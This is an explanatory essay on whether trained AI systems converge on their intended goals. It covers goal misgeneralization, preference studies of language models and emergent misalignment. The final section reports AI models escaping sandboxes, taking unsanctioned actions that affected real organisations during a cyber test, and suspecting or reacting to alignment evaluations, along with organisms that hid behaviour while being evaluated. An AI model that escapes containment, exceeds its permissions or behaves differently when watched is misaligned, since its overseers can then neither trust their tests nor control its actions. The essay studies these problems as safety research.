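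Eli Tyre offers social status as a goal that survived the move to the modern world. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre notes that people recognise and pursue status whether it comes from money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success. Some plan their careers around it for decades. Tyre later called the post badly written and defended the narrower claim that status seems to be a counterexample to the view that evolution can give people only goals close to their senses, such as a liking for sugar. Status is abstract, and no fixed list of sights or sounds marks it. Some writers had concluded from that view that evolution's failure to make people want fitness was inevitable.

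In reply, Byrnes suggests that the underlying drive is closer to a reward people get when someone else, especially a friend or idol, feels good about them. The reward would start with encounters in person and spread to similar situations, such as praise online. This could explain why the desire for status carried over so well even though evolution didn't install the concept of status. It also predicts that if people become attached to flattering digital companions, they will feel approved of without having any standing among other people.

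Tyre also raises the possibility that status only seems to have carried over because we define it as whatever people ended up seeking. Another reader observes that grooming is a sign of status among some primates, but that learning this didn't make him want to be groomed. Even if the desire for status did carry over, all humans inherited it from the same ancestors, so it would show that evolution can produce a durable abstract goal, but not that separate searches would arrive at the same one. Status hierarchies in many other social animals are better evidence that separate searches would do so, though only for animals that compete in groups.

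Other writers suggest that ethical reflection may be an attractor, meaning that many kinds of mind might come to reflect in similar ways. A system trained with a complicated reward might learn several conflicting values. It would then have to weigh them against one another and look for cases where a proposed rule gives an unacceptable result, much as moral philosophers do.

Similar methods of reflection need not lead to similar conclusions. Suppose two systems each resolve conflicts among their own values by averaging them, on a scale from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (complete concern for others). One starts with values of 0.2 and 0.6 and settles on 0.4, while the other starts with 0.7 and 0.9 and settles on 0.8. Both are then consistent, so neither has a reason to change further. If reflection had a stronger attractor, systems with different starting values would become more alike as they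 reflected. Language models would be a poor test of this unless they learned from different sources, because models trained on the same human writing could inherit their agreement from it.

### What follows from accepting or rejecting the analogy

Someone can accept that there is an attractor for capability and still think there is one for goals. Capability may be an attractor because many different tasks reward the same skills. If thousands of tasks also reward the same goal, and enough of them require different behavior from a system pursuing that goal than from one pursuing its correlates, the same reasoning predicts that goals will converge. Soares is right that this doesn't happen automatically. His argument shows that engineers have to provide the training in values, whereas the world provides training in reasoning without their help, but it doesn't show that engineers must fail.

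Rejecting the analogy with evolution removes one reason to worry about learned goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce the intended ones. Suppose you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that training would produce a seriously unintended goal. If the human case then doubled the odds, your estimate would rise to 46 per cent. If Pope later convinced you to ignore the human case, it would return to 30 per cent. The remaining worry comes from the fact that many goals can fit the same training data, which the toy model shows without reference to evolution.

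The positions agree more than the arguments for them suggest. Nearly all of them expect changes to the data or the reward to affect goals, so finding such an effect would not favour one position over another. A more informative test would check whether the goals change in the direction the engineers predicted, and whether that change persists in new situations.

| Position | New random seed | New data | New reward | What would count against it |
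|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is an attractor, goals are free | Goals may differ, or share the same fault | Goals change in ways that are hard to foresee | Goals follow correlates of the reward | Very capable systems reliably keep the intended goal in new situations |
| Evolution is uninformative, goals follow training | Little effect | Large, mostly predictable effect | Large, mostly predictable effect | Seeds or optimisers change goals greatly, or new capabilities often undo alignment |
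| Goals grow out of reward learning | Same drives, perhaps different interests | Drives attach to different things | Different drives | Very different rewards lead to the same goals |
| Fitness was never a target | Little effect if training favours the same traits | Matters if it changes which traits training favours | Systems want whatever it consistently favours | Systems consistently rewarded for one trait want something else in new situations |
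| Intermediate aims converge | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect if goals remain long-term | Capable systems with long-term goals pass up cheap, useful ways to keep running |
| Reflection leads to shared values | Differences shrink with reflection | Differences shrink with reflection | Differences shrink with reflection | Systems with different values stay apart however long they reflect |

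## What trained models show about learned goals

Researchers have run parts of this thought experiment on real networks, changing the random seed, the data or the training method and then testing the networks in new situations. But these tests measure behaviour, which can have causes other than goals. For example, a person may turn left at the same corner every morning out of habit, or steal on stage because they are playing a thief.

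Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a stricter definition, under which a network plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to each, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. A habit involves no such predictions, so it continues even when the action no longer brings its usual result. A persona, or character that a language model plays, may come with goals of its own, but a new prompt can replace it. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks plan in this sense.

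### A hundred runs from one starting point

One test of random seeds involved a rule for reading sentences rather than a goal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small part that gives the answer and in the random grouping of examples into batches. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

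McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences where word order matters. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such examples, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Some had learned to use grammar, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences contained the same words. Both rules worked about equally well on the original task, so training on that task's score could not select one over the other.

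Juneja and others later found that the two groups of networks lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. But the language models that evolution strategies and GRPO produced from a shared starting point lay on one plateau. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's landscape has many local minima that the search is about equally likely to reach, and that a learner with stronger built-in biases might give more consistent results.

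This favours the view that details of training such as the seed matter when the data fit more than one rule. It counts against Pope's expectation that they matter little, although he was writing about the values of large language models. BERT is tiny by current standards, and a model that already handled grammar well might learn the same rule every time.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues tested something closer to a goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still skilfully navigated to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

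Scores in this game can be misleading, because an agent running to the end often picks up a coin that happens to lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava, monsters and dead ends.

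Varying the training levels solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere. Like the labelled sweetener in the toy model, the varied levels showed which of two correlated things earned the reward. Pope and Simplicia would expect this, since the data determined what the agent pursued. But the result also illustrates Soares's worry, because the engineers had to know which correlation to break.

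Running to the right could just be a habit. Ngo and colleagues describe another of Langosco's experiments, in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting them, although most were now useless. Finding keys around a level takes more than repeating one movement, so this behavior looks more like a goal, though it doesn't establish that the agent was planning.

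Greater skill doesn't necessarily correct such a mistake. Suppose one part of a system predicts the consequences of its actions and another part scores them. In a small-scale version of Soares's argument, Ngo and colleagues point out that if the scores are wrong, better predictions will make the system pursue the wrong outcome more effectively.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), researchers trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes, then tested them in mazes where the cheese was away from the corner where they had learned to expect it. Mice that did badly at finding the cheese did well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate but were heading for the wrong place. How often this happened depended on the mix of training mazes and the training method.

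The researchers averaged their results over several seeds, which is good practice for comparing methods but hides whether separate runs learned the same goal. If mice find the cheese in half of the mazes on average, each mouse might find it half the time, or the seed might determine the goal, with half of the mice always finding the cheese and the others always going to the corner.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents from more than 100 training pipelines and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The aim is to predict how an agent will behave in a new environment from a description of its training. If such predictions became reliable, engineers could know a system's goals before observing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans' goals would have been very hard to predict in advance.

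### Whether larger models have the same preferences

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can compare many of them directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to give each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies slightly from one question to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

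P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all of a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models had more coherent preferences, and that different models' utilities became more alike as the models grew. They concluded that these value systems "go beyond simply parroting training biases". If so, there may be an attractor for goals, contrary to Soares's view.

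One problem is that models' answers about their preferences depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured how models' preferences changed with deployment context. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but rankings within more subjective categories changed, as did how much of one good a model would give up for another. Context mattered far more than rewording the questions or reordering the options, which earlier checks had tested.

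Exchange rates can change a lot even when utilities change only slightly. Suppose the utility of N units of a good is a × ln N + b, and a is 0.2 for two goods. If a new context raises b by 0.4 for one of them, the exchange rate between the two changes by a factor of e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4. A model can therefore rank goods the same way in two contexts but make very different decisions about how much of one to give up for another.

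*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found even stronger agreement between models. Ten leading models chose between responses to 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers scored each model on ten basic values, such as security. The scores of every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. But these correlations compare totals across dilemmas. If one model favours security in one dilemma and freedom in another, and a second model does the reverse, their totals are the same even though they disagreed both times.

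The models' answers also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human volunteers, so the models more likely learned their answers from human writing than arrived at the same values independently. The values that models endorsed in a questionnaire were poor predictors of their choices in the dilemmas (average correlation 0.32), and people's were only slightly better (0.41). The dilemmas measured only which response a model selected, not what it would do with real tools and a long task.

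Other evidence suggests that values become more consistent within each model but do not converge across models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) followed the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that each model's answers clustered more tightly in later generations. Training a model to follow instructions tightened the cluster further and moved it, but in different directions for different models. If values had a single strong attractor, we would expect the clusters to move towards the same place.

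### How data, method and starting point affect values

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the training data and the method. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three language models on them.

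Each model's score was the number of its answers that matched the first group divided by the number that matched either group, so 0.5 means it agreed equally with both. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more imbalanced than their data, so a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers gave Democratic answers more than 70 per cent of the time. On other questions, the preference shifted in the same direction but by less, and it stopped growing once one group's share of the training data passed about 70 per cent.

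These results support Pope's view that data shapes values in a largely predictable direction. But the size of the exaggeration depended more on the training method than on the model or survey topic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, exaggerated the imbalance more than methods that ended with GRPO. DPO and GRPO reward different things, so this doesn't contradict Pope's claim about replacing Adam with LION, which changes only how training follows the same gradient.

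A model's earlier training also had lasting effects. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of one model, with Democratic scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to make each version neutral. Further training on a roughly balanced set of example answers made all eleven neutral. DPO with a balanced set left their scores close to where they started, and some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't make certain versions neutral with any mixture of answers. Two developers who start with differently trained models could therefore use the same final data and method and still get models with different values.

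Liu and colleagues also used trained models to teach smaller ones. The smaller models picked up their teachers' preferences even when the teaching material contained no explicit questions of opinion. Someone who inspected that material for political content could easily have missed the effect, so it can be hard to foresee how data will influence a model.

Reward models can inherit values in a similar way. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten of them. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words related to agency, which covers achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words related to communion, which covers connection with others. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and Christian traced it to the original pretrained models. Like the goal in the toy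 landscape, these values seem to have stayed near where they started.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that this effect depends on the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers varied how much of the pretraining data showed an alternative behaviour. They then trained the model to avoid that behaviour, and later retrained it on the behaviour in a narrow area. On a hard task, more early exposure made the behaviour spread further. Its spread, relative to its strength in the narrow area, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, early exposure made little difference.

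Models can also draw the wrong lesson from the preferences they see. Suppose a person always chooses the more honest of two replies, and the honest reply is always the more formal one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) shows models choices like these, then separates the two features and asks models to predict the next choice. Every model tested tended to follow the superficial feature, here formality, more than the deeper value. This isn't always a mistake, since people do care about tone. The test also concerns a model's beliefs about someone else, so it bears most directly on Millidge's claim that models easily learn what people value.

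Models from the same developer gave more similar answers in this test than models from different developers. *Propensity Inference* (2026) assigned one of eight goals to each of 23 models and found that the effects of a given goal were more consistent within a family of models than between families. These similarities fit the idea that shared training produces shared values, but a developer's models have so much in common that we can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

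### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and even unpopular tastes in music and art.

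Emergent misalignment offers a good test of whether separate training runs learn the same thing, because different narrow data sets lead to similar broad behaviour. Anna Soligo and others reported in 2025 that the resulting models are also similar internally. They subtracted a model's average activity during good answers from its average activity during bad ones, which gives a direction in activity space. The directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Changing a model's activity along the direction made its behaviour better or worse.

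Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that this agreement depends on the format of the data. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code while keeping its content. The table shows the average similarity between directions from different versions of the same model.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
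| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the direction found in that version reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28 per cent. So the two versions had acquired similar faults through different internal changes, and using the insecure-code direction to repair both would have made the medical-advice version worse.

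Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be less than one in 1,000, although heads in some layers are probably more likely to rank highly than others.

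To test whether the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

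The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the top five heads had a larger effect than every random set tried. The result is also compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because all three copies learned from bad advice in the same format. The copies also started from identical weights, so the shared heads may be the parts of this model that are easiest to adapt. Other models could use different parts.

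There is some evidence that training tends towards broad misbehaviour. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and others argued in 2026 that a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than on one task only. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Broad misalignment may therefore be something like an attractor for a given model and data set. Different runs would then learn the same unintended behaviour, much as people everywhere share a liking for sweetness.

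Results are much less uniform across models and data sets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models on 13 data sets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to misalignment. Deception increased fairly consistently, but models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat all 104 combinations with new seeds, so random variation between runs could explain some of the differences between models.

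### Bad habits, bad characters or bad goals

Li and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment tended to give worse answers to questions that were more similar to their harmful training data. They measured similarity using each model's activity before the harmful training, and the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the badness of the answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This counts against the popular explanation they were testing, that the model adopts an evil persona, because such a model should answer badly on all kinds of question.

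This is also the best support so far for Pope's rule that training in one situation affects behaviour in similar situations. The rule lacked a measure of similarity, and the model's activity provides one. Engineers could have used this measure to predict, before training the model, where the bad behaviour would appear.

Li and colleagues also instructed four models that hadn't had the harmful training to be evil. On average, their answers showed almost no relationship with distance, as the persona account would predict for a real change of character. But the models differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after harmful training, so in at least that model the test doesn't distinguish a persona from trained misalignment.

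Other results make the behaviour look more like a fragile habit than a settled goal, which would be unlikely to change because of stray text in a question. When Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of eight questions, the answers' scores for evil varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small amounts of training could repeatedly switch misalignment on and off, and that misalignment was sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data.

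Liu and colleagues measured stability directly by trying to reverse the political preferences they had trained. Some of their models had two stages of Republican training, while others had neutral training followed by Republican training. Both groups ended up with Republican preferences. One type of intervention on the running model reversed 2 per cent of answers in the consistently trained group and 10 per cent in the other. Further training reversed 20 and 36 per cent, respectively. So models with similar preferences can differ in how easily those preferences are reversed, and testing the preferences alone won't reveal the difference.

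Persistence under interference isn't enough to meet Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal, because a habit can persist too. To identify a goal, researchers would have to block a system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another, or find the predictions inside the network and show that the system's choices depend on them. None of these studies of emergent misalignment did either.

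### When a model suspects a test

Tests of commercial models suggest that behaviour can also change between versions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely in controlled tests to escape from sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain a model.

This seems to favour the view that behaviour follows training and that engineers can correct it as capability grows, but Anthropic didn't set out to isolate a cause, and many things may have changed between versions. A model could also stay inside the sandbox because it has learned to respect limits, has learned to avoid this particular action, or suspects a test.

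The third possibility is serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose that a model breaks out in 40 per cent of the cases where it suspects nothing, but in only 1 per cent of those where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, its overall rate is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 40, or about 2.6 per cent. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and AISI's figure comes from different tests, but a low escape rate alone can't rule it out.

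Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate noticing a test from acting differently because of it. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model rated how far awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The judge connected this awareness to a specific choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

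Behaviour also varies between runs of the same model. AISI gave an earlier version, Mythos 5, a simulated network to break into, with internet access and without some of its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The weights were the same in every run, so if two models behave differently in one run each, that doesn't show they have different goals. At that rate of misbehaviour, a set of ten runs would show none about 10 per cent of the time, and a researcher who ran only those ten would think the model was safe.

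Even a simple system can pass a test without having the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues describe digital organisms, small programs that mutate and compete inside a computer, which evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards, because selection had acted only on what they did while researchers were measuring them.
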